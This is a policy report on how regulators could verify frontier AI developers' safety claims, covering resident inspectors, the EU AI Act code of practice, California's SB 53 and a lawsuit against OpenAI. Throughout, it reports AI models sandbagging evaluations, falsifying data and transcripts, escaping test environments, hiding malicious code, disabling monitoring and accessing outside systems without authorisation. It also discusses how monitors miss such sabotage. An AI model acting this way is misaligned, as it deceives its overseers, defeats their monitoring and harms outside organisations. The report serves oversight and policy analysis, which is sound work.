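The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed its own inspectors at nuclear plants since the late 1970s, generally at least two at each site. Plant owners pay fees that cover most of the commission's budget, but the commission hires the inspectors, assigns them and sets their pay. It normally limits a posting to seven years. Its regulations give the inspectors the same immediate access as regular plant employees and forbid the plant to warn staff that an inspector is coming.

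These are strong protections, but they did not prevent a serious failure at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002, workers found that acid from leaking cooling water had eaten a cavity into the steel lid of the reactor, leaving only a thin inner lining. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2004 that the resident inspectors had seen warning signs, including acid deposits on the lid and clogged air filters, but had not recognised how serious they were. The commission also considered the operator a good performer, so it inspected less and asked fewer questions.

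The operator had also misled the commission, which had inspectors on the site every day. In 2006 its nuclear subsidiary accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly given the commission false information, and agreed to pay $28 million. The inspectors already had evidence of the problem, so more access would not have helped unless someone had understood what that evidence meant. An AI evaluator could similarly fail to see what an odd transcript means, and could easily do so at a developer with a reputation for taking safety seriously.

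### Examiners inside large banks

Federal regulators also keep teams of examiners at the largest American banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) employs its own examiners and funds itself mainly through fees on banks. It rotates the examiner in charge of a large bank every five years. Under federal law, senior examiners must wait a year after leaving the government before taking a job at a bank they oversaw.

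After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to review its supervision. In his 2009 report, Beim found that examiners were too deferential to banks and that a consensus-seeking culture discouraged staff from raising concerns. Some interviewees said colleagues had adopted the banks' point of view soon after arriving. If this can happen within weeks, a limit of five or seven years addresses only part of the problem.

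The most instructive case for AI is JPMorgan's "London Whale" loss of 2012, in which one trading unit lost at least $6.2 billion. The OCC had dozens of examiners at the bank. A Senate subcommittee found in 2013 that the bank had left important information about the unit out of its routine reports to the OCC. Other reports showed that the unit had repeatedly broken its risk limits, but the examiners failed to follow up. Although the examiners worked inside the bank, they were still vulnerable to selective disclosure because they relied on the bank to send them the right reports.

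An evaluator at Harrow would need automatic access to every test log, including discarded ones, rather than a weekly summary from the safety team. Someone who works outside Harrow should also review a sample of the evaluator's decisions, because an outsider is more likely to notice undue deference to the company. In Gujarat, engineers provided a similar check on pollution auditors by repeating their readings.

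### Boeing's employees as the regulator's representatives

By contrast, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying its aircraft. These employees represent the FAA, but Boeing pays their salaries and manages their careers. They had no rotation like that of nuclear inspectors and could spend their whole careers at the company.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after an automated system repeatedly pushed their noses down. Boeing had test data showing that one of its pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when the system activated by mistake, a delay the pilot considered catastrophic. In a 2020 report, the House transportation committee found that four Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this result but did not tell the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents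 in that role said they had felt undue pressure.

Congress responded in 2020 by giving the FAA more control over who may represent it and by penalising companies that interfere with these representatives, but they still work for the manufacturer. Delegation has an advantage because Boeing's engineers understood the aircraft better than most officials could, and AI developers could make the same argument about their own safety researchers. But that expertise does little good if these employees cannot safely report what they know. Public employment would not fully solve this, because the committee also found that FAA managers had overruled the agency's own experts at Boeing's urging.

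Experience in the three industries suggests that the state should employ the evaluators, or at least control their pay and assignments. If developers had to fund the scheme, they could pay the state a fixed fee, as nuclear plant operators do, without deciding who received the money.

Rotation is harder to arrange for AI. If 24 evaluators served three years each, about eight would change post every year. With so few experts available, California would want to move them between developers. But an evaluator who moved from Harrow to a rival would know Harrow's training methods, which would give the rival a strong reason to hire them. A one-year ban on working for any covered developer would make such hires less tempting. It would also discourage some applicants, so the state would probably have to pay evaluators more. Staggered postings would let at least one evaluator at each company stay long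 enough to know its systems.

### What an evaluator on the inside could detect

A resident evaluator would help most with changes made between audits. A yearly audit of OpenAI completed in June 2026 would have covered none of the three major models the company released between July and November. A resident evaluator could repeat a test whenever Harrow changed Tern, and check that Harrow was using the same version it had tested. The evaluator could also notice if Harrow switched off a monitor after the auditors had left.

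A resident evaluator would also make selective disclosure harder, provided the logs were complete. If Harrow shelved a test that went badly, an evaluator with automatic access to the logs could see the result the same day and ask why the test was shelved before anyone had prepared an explanation. Staff could also report the test to someone nearby, and AB 1 would strengthen protections for whistleblowers. Harrow could still hide a test by running it on computers the evaluator did not know about, or by discussing it only in private.

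A resident would have the greatest advantage over a tester when examining internal use. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of evaluation far less often in real coding sessions than in OpenAI's replays of them, so an evaluator who read real sessions would see more of how the model behaves when it does not think it is being tested. Suppose Tern falsified data in 0.17% of its real work, the rate at which Astra did so in Apollo's test. A random sample of 1,000 sessions would then have an 82% chance of including at least one case. At ten minutes a session, one person could read the sample in a little over four weeks.

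The evaluator would still have to recognise the falsification. Redwood's auditors had 90 minutes for each project and did little better than chance at detecting skilled sabotage. Embedded evaluators might do better with more time and familiarity, but nobody has tested them in a blind exercise. California could test them cheaply by having a separate team plant deceptive transcripts among the sessions and counting how many the evaluators found.

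Having state evaluators inside the company also doesn't make a formal test more convincing to a model that recognises tests. Real sessions could lose some of their advantage too if Tern learned from company documents that state evaluators read its work, because it might then treat ordinary sessions as tests. And if Harrow used each falsification the evaluators found to train Tern, they would find fewer cases, but they could not tell from their sample alone whether Tern had become more honest or better at hiding what it did.

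## The European Union's code of practice and AI Office

California's embedded evaluators are still a proposal, but the European Union already has legal power to inspect frontier models. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has allowed the European Commission, the EU's executive, to demand a developer's records, test its models, restrict their sale and fine the company. The Commission exercises these powers through its AI Office. The Act reserves its strictest duties on general-purpose AI for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. AB 1 would set the same threshold in California.

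Developers assess their own models and decide when to release them. External evaluators carry out some of the tests. The AI Office receives the developers' reports and can investigate, but it does not approve models before release. Most of the detail is in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary document that independent experts drafted to help developers comply with the AI Act.

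### What the code requires on deception

The code's safety and security chapter requires developers to assess every covered model for four risks: weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Loss of control means people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and the code lists deception among the possible causes. It defines deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others. One of its examples is a model that detects that it is being evaluated and underperforms, so the definition explicitly covers sandbagging.

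The code requires developers to use state-of-the-art techniques to minimise the risk that a model deceives its testers, and suggests further training as one of them. The UK institute's blue team used this technique to expose a model that was deliberately underperforming. The code also lists evaluation awareness among the capabilities to consider when identifying risks. Developers must also ensure that test results are a fair guide to behaviour outside the test, for example by documenting how the test differs from real use.

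This comes closer to a deception-detection rule than anything in the American statutes, but it sets no minimum number of runs and no limit on evaluation awareness. Harrow, the invented developer, would struggle to defend a token test as the state of the art. But it might defend 1,000 runs of a better test even if its model, Tern, recognised that it was being tested in half of them, and the AI Office would have to argue case by case that such testing was inadequate.

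Developers also set their own limits. Each must define measurable tiers of risk, add a safety margin in case tests understate the model's abilities, and stop developing, releasing or using the model if the risk is unacceptable. The tiers must refer to capabilities but need not refer to tendencies, so Harrow could comply without setting any limit on how often Tern deceives.

By the day of release, the developer must send the AI Office a report on the model, unredacted except where national security law requires redactions. The report must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, and at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. If Tern falsified data in four of 1,000 runs, five random transcripts would have a 2% chance of including one of the four. Harrow must also supply any transcript that materially affects the understanding of a risk, but Harrow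 first decides which transcripts qualify. The AI Office can ask for a larger sample.

### When outsiders must test the model

The code requires independent external evaluation of each systemic risk in addition to the developer's own tests, with two exceptions. One is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that was already assessed or was on the market before the code appeared. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference on simple benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk, and the developer must foresee no materially different danger from it.

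A sandbagging model could pass the benchmark part of this test by underperforming. The code offers some protection, because a developer loses the exception if it knows of a difference in the model's tendencies that could materially increase the risk. But a developer that hasn't detected the sandbagging wouldn't know of that difference, and the exception would let it skip the outside evaluation that might have found it.

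The other exception applies when a developer searches early and still cannot appoint a qualified evaluator. A public call open for 20 business days is a sufficient search. The developer must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Developers may use this exception often because so few evaluators are available. A developer could also end up qualifying for it by offering terms too unattractive for evaluators to accept.

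The code entitles evaluators to adequate access, information, time and computing resources. Where appropriate, this includes access to the model's internal activity, its chains of thought, relevant training data and a version with the fewest safety restrictions. The code gives 20 business days as an example of a suitable period for most evaluations. OpenAI has signed the code, but Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra. This suggests that the code has not yet made longer evaluations normal, though it does not by itself establish a breach, since the 20-day figure is only an example and other outsiders also tested Astra.

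After release, developers must generally give external evaluators free access to the model and its chains of thought. They may not train on the evaluators' tests without permission, which makes it harder to train a model specifically to pass them. They also may not retaliate against evaluators who test responsibly, and they normally may not delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days. METR had no comparable right to publish in August, when OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report.

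The independence rule is less precise. The developer still chooses the evaluator, but the evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and must be free to reach its own conclusions. The code does not specify what share of an evaluator's income may come from one client, or whether free computing power counts as financial dependence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the AI Office held on these questions. The AI Office has also sought advice on placing evaluators inside developers, according to the Commission's *Call for participants*.

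### Developers that sign and developers that don't

The Act binds developers of the models it covers, whether or not they sign the code. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, a developer of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it using state-of-the-art protocols, document adversarial testing, assess and mitigate systemic risks, and report serious incidents. The article doesn't mention external evaluators, so a developer that has not signed the code could argue that its own tests are enough.

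A developer that signs can demonstrate compliance with the AI Act by following the code, which should reduce its paperwork and legal uncertainty, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. But following the code is not conclusive proof of compliance. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek are not listed as signatories, and would have to show compliance by other means.

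A signatory that broke a promise in the code would not automatically face a fine, because the Commission can fine companies only for breaching the Act. The broken promise would still be useful evidence. If most leading developers test for sandbagging in a certain way, a company that does less will struggle to claim that its evaluation reflects the state of the art.

### The AI Office's powers

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later. Models released before the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, delayed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change the Commission's enforcement powers for general-purpose models. The European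 Commission's *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101* pages show the law as it stood on 27 July 2026 and mark no changes by the Omnibus.

| Article | Power | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and other information | The Commission needs them to assess compliance |
| 92 | Test a model, or appoint independent experts to do so | The information is insufficient, or the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk |
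| 93 | Request safety measures, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The measure is necessary and appropriate; for risk mitigation, an Article 92 evaluation must first raise serious concern |
| 101 | Fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The developer broke the Act, gave misleading information, or refused access or a requested measure, intentionally or negligently |

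The 3% limit is far above Illinois's $1 million maximum for a first violation. For companies with turnover below €500 million, the €15 million limit is higher than the 3% limit.

Article 93 lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and legal representatives. Oddly, it does not mention Article 55, which requires evaluating models for systemic risk. If Harrow's deception test were inadequate, the Commission could fine Harrow for breaching Article 55, but it would have to evaluate Tern before requesting specific risk mitigation.

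For such an evaluation, the Commission can get better access than any outsider discussed so far has had. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to request every level of access that the developer's employees have, including access to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the computers that run it. Evaluators can inspect and modify the system while they interact with it, so they could test whether evaluation awareness affects its behaviour. Where confidentiality requires it, the Commission can also make the developer switch off logging of the evaluators' work, which would prevent the developer from learning what they test.

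The Commission appoints the experts. It must consider any contracts the experts have had with any developer over at least the previous 12 months, as well as shared ownership, staff or resources. This is stricter than letting developers hire their own evaluators, but it could exclude many of the people with the most relevant experience. Developers may object to an expert, for example for lacking independence, but they cannot veto the appointment.

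### What the Commission has enforced

The European Commission begins with technical discussions with developers and uses its formal powers when discussions are not enough. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their Article 55 duties. The Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

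The first hard cases concern the summer's incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes investigations of OpenAI, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and of Anthropic, after one of its models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission's questions to leading developers covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models in use.

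In November the Commission asked the two companies for more information about how many incidents had occurred, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor. The code already gives a less readable chain of thought as an example of a change that developers should report.

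A Commission spokesperson said in September that the EU could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But by early December, the Commission had announced no fine, compulsory restriction or recall under these powers. It has shown that it will demand evidence from the largest developers, but it has not yet shown how it will respond if that evidence is unsatisfactory.

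The Commission may also lack jurisdiction over some of the conduct. Constantin reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers tests before release, because it exempts research and development. OpenAI could argue that the Act doesn't cover the internal research model that ran most of the agents in the attack on Hugging Face, because that model was never on the market. The Commission could cite Article 55, which expressly covers risks arising from a model's development, but the duty to manage those risks may apply only to models that eventually reach the market. The Commission would have a stronger case over GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model that ran the rest of the agents.

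The AI Office's capacity is also uncertain. The Commission put its total staff at more than 125 in 2025, including lawyers, economists, policy specialists and administrators. There appears to be no public figure for how many of them can test a frontier model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain, which considered the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Auditing eight developers in reasonable depth could take about 110 full-time auditors, so the Office probably has to test selectively and rely heavily on what developers report. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, Pour Demain and others also ask the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about their evaluation results and use of computing power.

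### From a sandbagging finding to a fine

Suppose Harrow has signed the code and hires an external evaluator to test Tern's knowledge of dangerous biology. Harrow's framework requires stronger safeguards for any model that scores above 60%. Tern scores 35%. The evaluator then trains Tern briefly on a few correct answers to other questions, and Tern's score rises to 70%.

The code requires Harrow to minimise underestimates of a model's abilities whatever their cause, so Harrow should use the higher score even though the rise does not prove that Tern underperformed on purpose. Harrow would then have to add the safeguards and reassess Tern before release.

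Suppose instead that Harrow argues that the training taught Tern new skills, and releases the model based on the 35% score. Harrow must include the evaluator's report in its own report to the AI Office if the evaluator's report is available and confidentiality allows. The evaluator has no separate duty to alert the Office. If Harrow left the finding out, the Office might learn of it only from a complaint, a whistleblower or the evaluator's own publication. Harrow's report is due on the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if the Office accepts that Harrow is acting in good faith, so Tern could be on sale before anyone at the Office had read the report.

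The Office would probably begin with a technical discussion, then use Article 91 to demand the test logs. If Harrow supplied only the runs that produced the 35% score, the Commission could fine it for giving incomplete information. This violation would be much easier to prove than sandbagging, because the Commission would only need to show what Harrow knew and withheld.

If the logs were inconclusive, the Office could consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, and evaluate Tern under Article 92. Its experts could repeat the training with new questions and compare Tern with models known to be honest. A large, repeatable rise would support a serious concern about the risk, and the Commission could then request safeguards or restrict Tern. In an urgent case, it could order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, based on preliminary evidence of a breach.

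To fine Harrow for an inadequate evaluation, the Commission would have to send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. It would then have to show that Harrow broke the Act intentionally or negligently. The evaluator's warning would be strong evidence of negligence. If Harrow had an annual turnover of €2 billion, the maximum fine would be €60 million. The Court of Justice could cancel, reduce or increase any fine the Commission imposed.

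No step in this process requires proof of the model's motive, but the process could be slow. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, and each request for information restarts that period, up to ten years in total, not counting time spent in court. Developers replace their models every few months, so the Commission might impose a fine long after Tern had left the market. Only the power to restrict a model is likely to protect the public while the model is still in use.

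### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

The AI Act does not require a yearly outside audit, but the code requires signatories to review their own frameworks at least every 12 months. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, does require yearly outside audits for online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Those audits are the best available evidence of what happens when technology companies must hire auditors.

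The platforms choose and pay the auditors. The law bars fees that depend on the result, limits an auditor to ten consecutive years with one client, and restricts related consulting for a year before and after the audit. Large accounting firms did much of the first round of audits, published in late 2024. EY audited Google and Meta, and KPMG audited TikTok, while X hired the consultancy FTI and Wikipedia used Holistic AI, a specialist company. The regulators receive the full reports even when the published versions are redacted. The Illinois audit law does not guarantee this.

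Auditors recorded failings at many of the platforms, usually on a minority of the duties they examined. A single negative conclusion makes the auditor's overall opinion negative, so the number of negative opinions is a poor measure of how serious the failings were. Still, the results show that auditors paid by their clients will sometimes report breaches, at least when the law requires a separate conclusion on each duty. Nobody has repeated a random sample of these audits, as engineers did in Gujarat, so the number of failings the auditors missed is unknown.

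Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, researchers at Oxford, warned in 2021 that platforms could capture auditors who depended on them for business. Other critics object that the law's duties are vague, so auditors often had to rely on the platforms' own definitions and benchmarks. An auditor could then find that a platform had met its own standard for acting "diligently" without judging whether that standard was good enough. AI auditors would have the same difficulty with Harrow's definition of an adequate deception test. Some auditors also declined to reach conclusions on duties that the Commission was already investigating, even though an independent opinion might have been most useful there.

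The case behind the Commission's best-known penalty under the law did not start with an audit. The Commission opened it against X in December 2023, almost a year before the first audit reports appeared, and fined the company €120 million two years later. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), it opened another investigation of X in January 2026, after manipulated sexual images appeared on the platform. Platform regulators can often see such problems by using the service. Sandbagging, or a deception test that a developer shelved, would leave far less public evidence, so an AI regulator would depend more on what auditors found inside the company.

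## California's safety law and its lawsuit against OpenAI

California relies on what developers disclose, what their employees report and what its attorney general can prove in court. It does not require developers to hire an auditor, and it has no equivalent of the EU's AI Office. Its main law on frontier AI, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. But when the attorney general sued OpenAI in November over the attack on Hugging Face, the complaint's caption cited two older laws instead.

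### What SB 53 requires

The law follows *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which based its recommendations on "trust but verify". One version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but late amendments removed the requirement, according to a California Legislature analysis. Developers carry out the remaining duties themselves.

Large frontier developers must follow their published safety frameworks and review them every year. A framework must explain, among other things, how the company uses outside assessors, protects unreleased models from theft and responds to safety incidents. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally.

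Every frontier developer, large or not, must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. The limit is 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. No frontier developer may make misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers also may not mislead the public about whether they follow their frameworks.

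Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, and only large developers face them. Penalties depend on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation. Suppose Harrow, the invented developer, promises in its framework to run a deception test 3,000 times before each release, but runs it only 1,000 times on its model Tern. A court could establish the breach by counting the runs. But the attorney general would first have to learn of the breach, and the act gives no agency a right to inspect Harrow's logs.

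### Employees as informants

The state will need whistleblowers to learn whether companies comply, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. SB 53 forbids developers to silence or punish a "covered employee" who reports concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with suitable responsibilities. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and give the employee monthly updates on the investigation.

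The law's whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). A member of Harrow's safety team would qualify, but an engineer on another team who saw a shelved deception test might not, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. An outside evaluator would not qualify, because Harrow doesn't employ them.

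A whistleblower can also supply information that an auditor cannot. An employee who attended the meeting where Harrow decided to shelve the test knows the reason, even if nobody wrote it down. But shelving the test would violate SB 53 only if Harrow had promised to disclose such results or had made a misleading statement about them, so a cautious employee might doubt that the law protected anyone who reported it. Whistleblowing also cannot reveal problems that nobody has noticed.

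### Where New York differs

New York's RAISE Act was originally more demanding than California's law. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) praised the version that passed the legislature for requiring reasonable safeguards and barring developers from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. Under that version, a court could have found a company's safety plan too weak even if the company had followed it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it to be more like California's law, which removed that possibility.

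New York's amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Compared with SB 53, it gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeated violations. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write regulations and must report every year. That office could ask developers for more detail about their deception tests as methods improve, which no Californian agency can do under SB 53. However, New York's act has no whistleblower protections of its own.

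### When deception counts as an incident

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm. The first is the theft or alteration of a model's weights that leads to death or injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The third is a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. Late amendments limited this kind to cases of death or injury, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. The fourth kind concerns deception, and the attack on Hugging Face could qualify only as this kind, because nothing suggests that it hurt anyone or cost anything close to $1 billion.

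Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) summarises the deception clause. Each phrase of the clause is hard to apply to the July attack.

The act defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, whether or not the model is on sale. OpenAI therefore could not avoid the clause simply by pointing out that it never released the research model behind most of the attack, although that argument might succeed under the EU's AI Act.

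The act does not define **deceptive techniques against the developer**. An agent that escapes a closed test environment through a software flaw has evaded a control, but it has not necessarily deceived anyone. The transcripts that agents falsified, apparently to fool the benchmark's automated scorer, are better evidence of deception. The attorney general could argue that fooling the scorer also deceives the company that relies on it. OpenAI could reply that cheating on a test is different from deceiving the company that set it. One agent also hid malicious code behind a harmless description, which is clearly deceptive, but its target was Hugging Face rather than OpenAI.

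**To subvert controls or monitoring.** The agents were trying to evade monitoring that did not exist, since the scorer never read their transcripts. But the legal phrase describes a purpose, so a court might decide that their mistaken belief was enough. The court would then have to establish a model's purpose from its chain of thought, which may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

The exception for tests designed to elicit the behaviour probably does not apply. The attack began during a test, but ExploitGym measures whether a model can exploit a specified flaw, not whether it deceives its developer. Without the exception, the companies that looked hardest for deception would have the most to report. But with it, the state may never receive the results of the most informative tests, and a developer could try to stretch the exception by describing a broad test as designed to elicit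 every kind of misconduct.

**Materially increased catastrophic risk.** The act's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, which fairly describes what happened in July. But the act does not specify a baseline for the increase or how large an increase is material. Suppose the July attack showed that the yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack by such agents was 1 in 1,000, when people had thought it was 1 in 10,000. The attorney general could point to a tenfold increase, and OpenAI could say that the risk was still only 0.1%. Nobody can measure either probability with any confidence, and the developer makes the first judgement about whether to report.

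The start date of the 15 days is also uncertain. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. If the 15 days had started by then, the deadline was no later than 5 August. But the investigators found the falsified transcripts only on their third visit. If the falsification made the incident reportable, and OpenAI had not noticed it, the 15 days would have started with that discovery, and might never have started if OpenAI had not invited the investigators back.

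These ambiguities help explain why the office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who sponsors the ASSURE Act, says it is unclear whether the attack met the reporting threshold. Her bill would widen the definition to cover the summer's incidents. The public cannot easily find out whether OpenAI filed a report, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law.

A later discovery may fit the clause better. Boone reports that, according to the state's complaint, OpenAI said in early October that agents in internal use had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This was the developer's real monitoring, and the agents were not in a test. The attorney general would still have to show that the agents used deception, rather than openly switching off the monitoring, and that the episode demonstrated a material increase in catastrophic risk.

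### The lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the case in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026 against OpenAI Group PBC, which runs the business, and the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls it. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state's public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares.

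California alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. According to the state, OpenAI instead removed protections that it uses in public models, broke its own internal policies, and missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. The state argues that the attack was therefore foreseeable, and that OpenAI's way of testing endangers anyone with an internet-connected computer.

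SB 53 could still enter the case, although the caption does not mention it. California courts let a plaintiff treat a breach of another statute as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. The state could use SB 53 this way if it proved that OpenAI had broken its published framework or failed to report an incident. It does not need SB 53 to sue, because the Unfair Competition Law also bans unfair and fraudulent practices, and those bans do not depend on another statute.

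The older laws have advantages for the state. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the attorney general can prove a fraudulent practice by showing that a statement was likely to deceive the public, without proving a catastrophic risk or that anyone at OpenAI meant to mislead. A public nuisance claim can address dangerous testing even if OpenAI never said anything false about it. But both laws are very general, so OpenAI can argue that they gave it no warning of what monitoring it had to do.

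The state wants court orders that would make OpenAI stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. It also wants OpenAI to return improperly obtained money, surrender any profits from the violations, and pay $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The total penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted 80 incidents once for each of the two defendants, the penalty would be $400,000, less than SB 53's maximum for a single violation. If it counted one violation for each of a million misled customers, each defendant could owe $2.5 billion. A California appeals court accepted a large count in 2022, when it upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson based on the number of individual misleading communications about its pelvic mesh products.

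OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit seems to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had strengthened its safeguards, published technical and independent reports, and engaged constructively with the attorney general. Incidents at other developers support his first point, but they don't show that OpenAI described its own controls accurately.

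The case is at an early stage, and the court has not ruled on whether the claims are valid. Bonta defended the suit in his newsletter on 22 November, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

Four non-profit organisations, including the consumer group Public Citizen, have prepared a broader case under the same Unfair Competition Law. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies as defendants. It lists incidents beyond Hugging Face, including unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report to Philadelphia's police. Private groups could not sue for penalties under SB 53. A broader claim depends more on showing that the companies cannot control their models at all, which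 is much harder to prove than a misleading statement about one company's monitoring.

### What the state knows, and how it found out

Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 30 September. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state says OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. This looks like selective disclosure, but the two figures may not use the same definition or cover the same period. Someone would have to review the incidents one by one to find out.

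Outside investigators supplied part of the public evidence on the attack. The complaint's figure of about 700 agents matches the one Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt published in August. California also says in the complaint that third parties helped identify similar attacks by OpenAI's agents. The evaluator METR had told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, as Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*.

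The investigators' report could also help OpenAI. If the state argues that OpenAI's models habitually deceive the staff who supervise them, OpenAI can cite the report's finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people. The state could reply that the investigators relied on an OpenAI model for most of the reading.

By the state's account, OpenAI has given it less than it gave the investigators. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, though OpenAI may dispute that description. The investigators, whom OpenAI had invited and who had no legal powers, saw more than a thousand transcripts with the agents' raw chains of thought. Any system that relies on lawsuits faces this problem, because the threat of a penalty gives a company a reason to withhold the evidence the state needs.

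### The first year of "trust but verify"

The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, reviewed SB 53's approach in November 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as a way to gather evidence before making stricter rules. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies verify the companies' claims.

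The year produced much more evidence of danger than of verification. Models found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, which had previously been hypothetical risks. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They say the state must also work out basic matters, including how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports.

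Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step. That description fits the law's disclosure rules, which let the attorney general enforce published promises. It fits verification less well, because the law requires no audit and gives the Office of Emergency Services no right to test a model. Some contributors to the report have also moved to organisations with a stake in this assessment, though this does not discredit the report. One writer has joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group now works at OpenAI.

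### What a court can decide without an auditor

A judge can compare a company's promises with its records. If OpenAI said it monitored every experiment constantly, the court can ask who was on duty in July, which alerts they received and when they read them. The parties can demand internal documents and question employees under oath, which the August investigators could not do. This evidence may be enough to show that a statement was misleading, even if nobody can say how often OpenAI's models deceive.

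The court could also order OpenAI to preserve evidence, including the research model that the August investigators could not run. If the state showed that the model was relevant, a judge could let an expert test it. California judges can appoint a neutral expert, so the court would not have to rely entirely on experts whom the two sides choose and pay.

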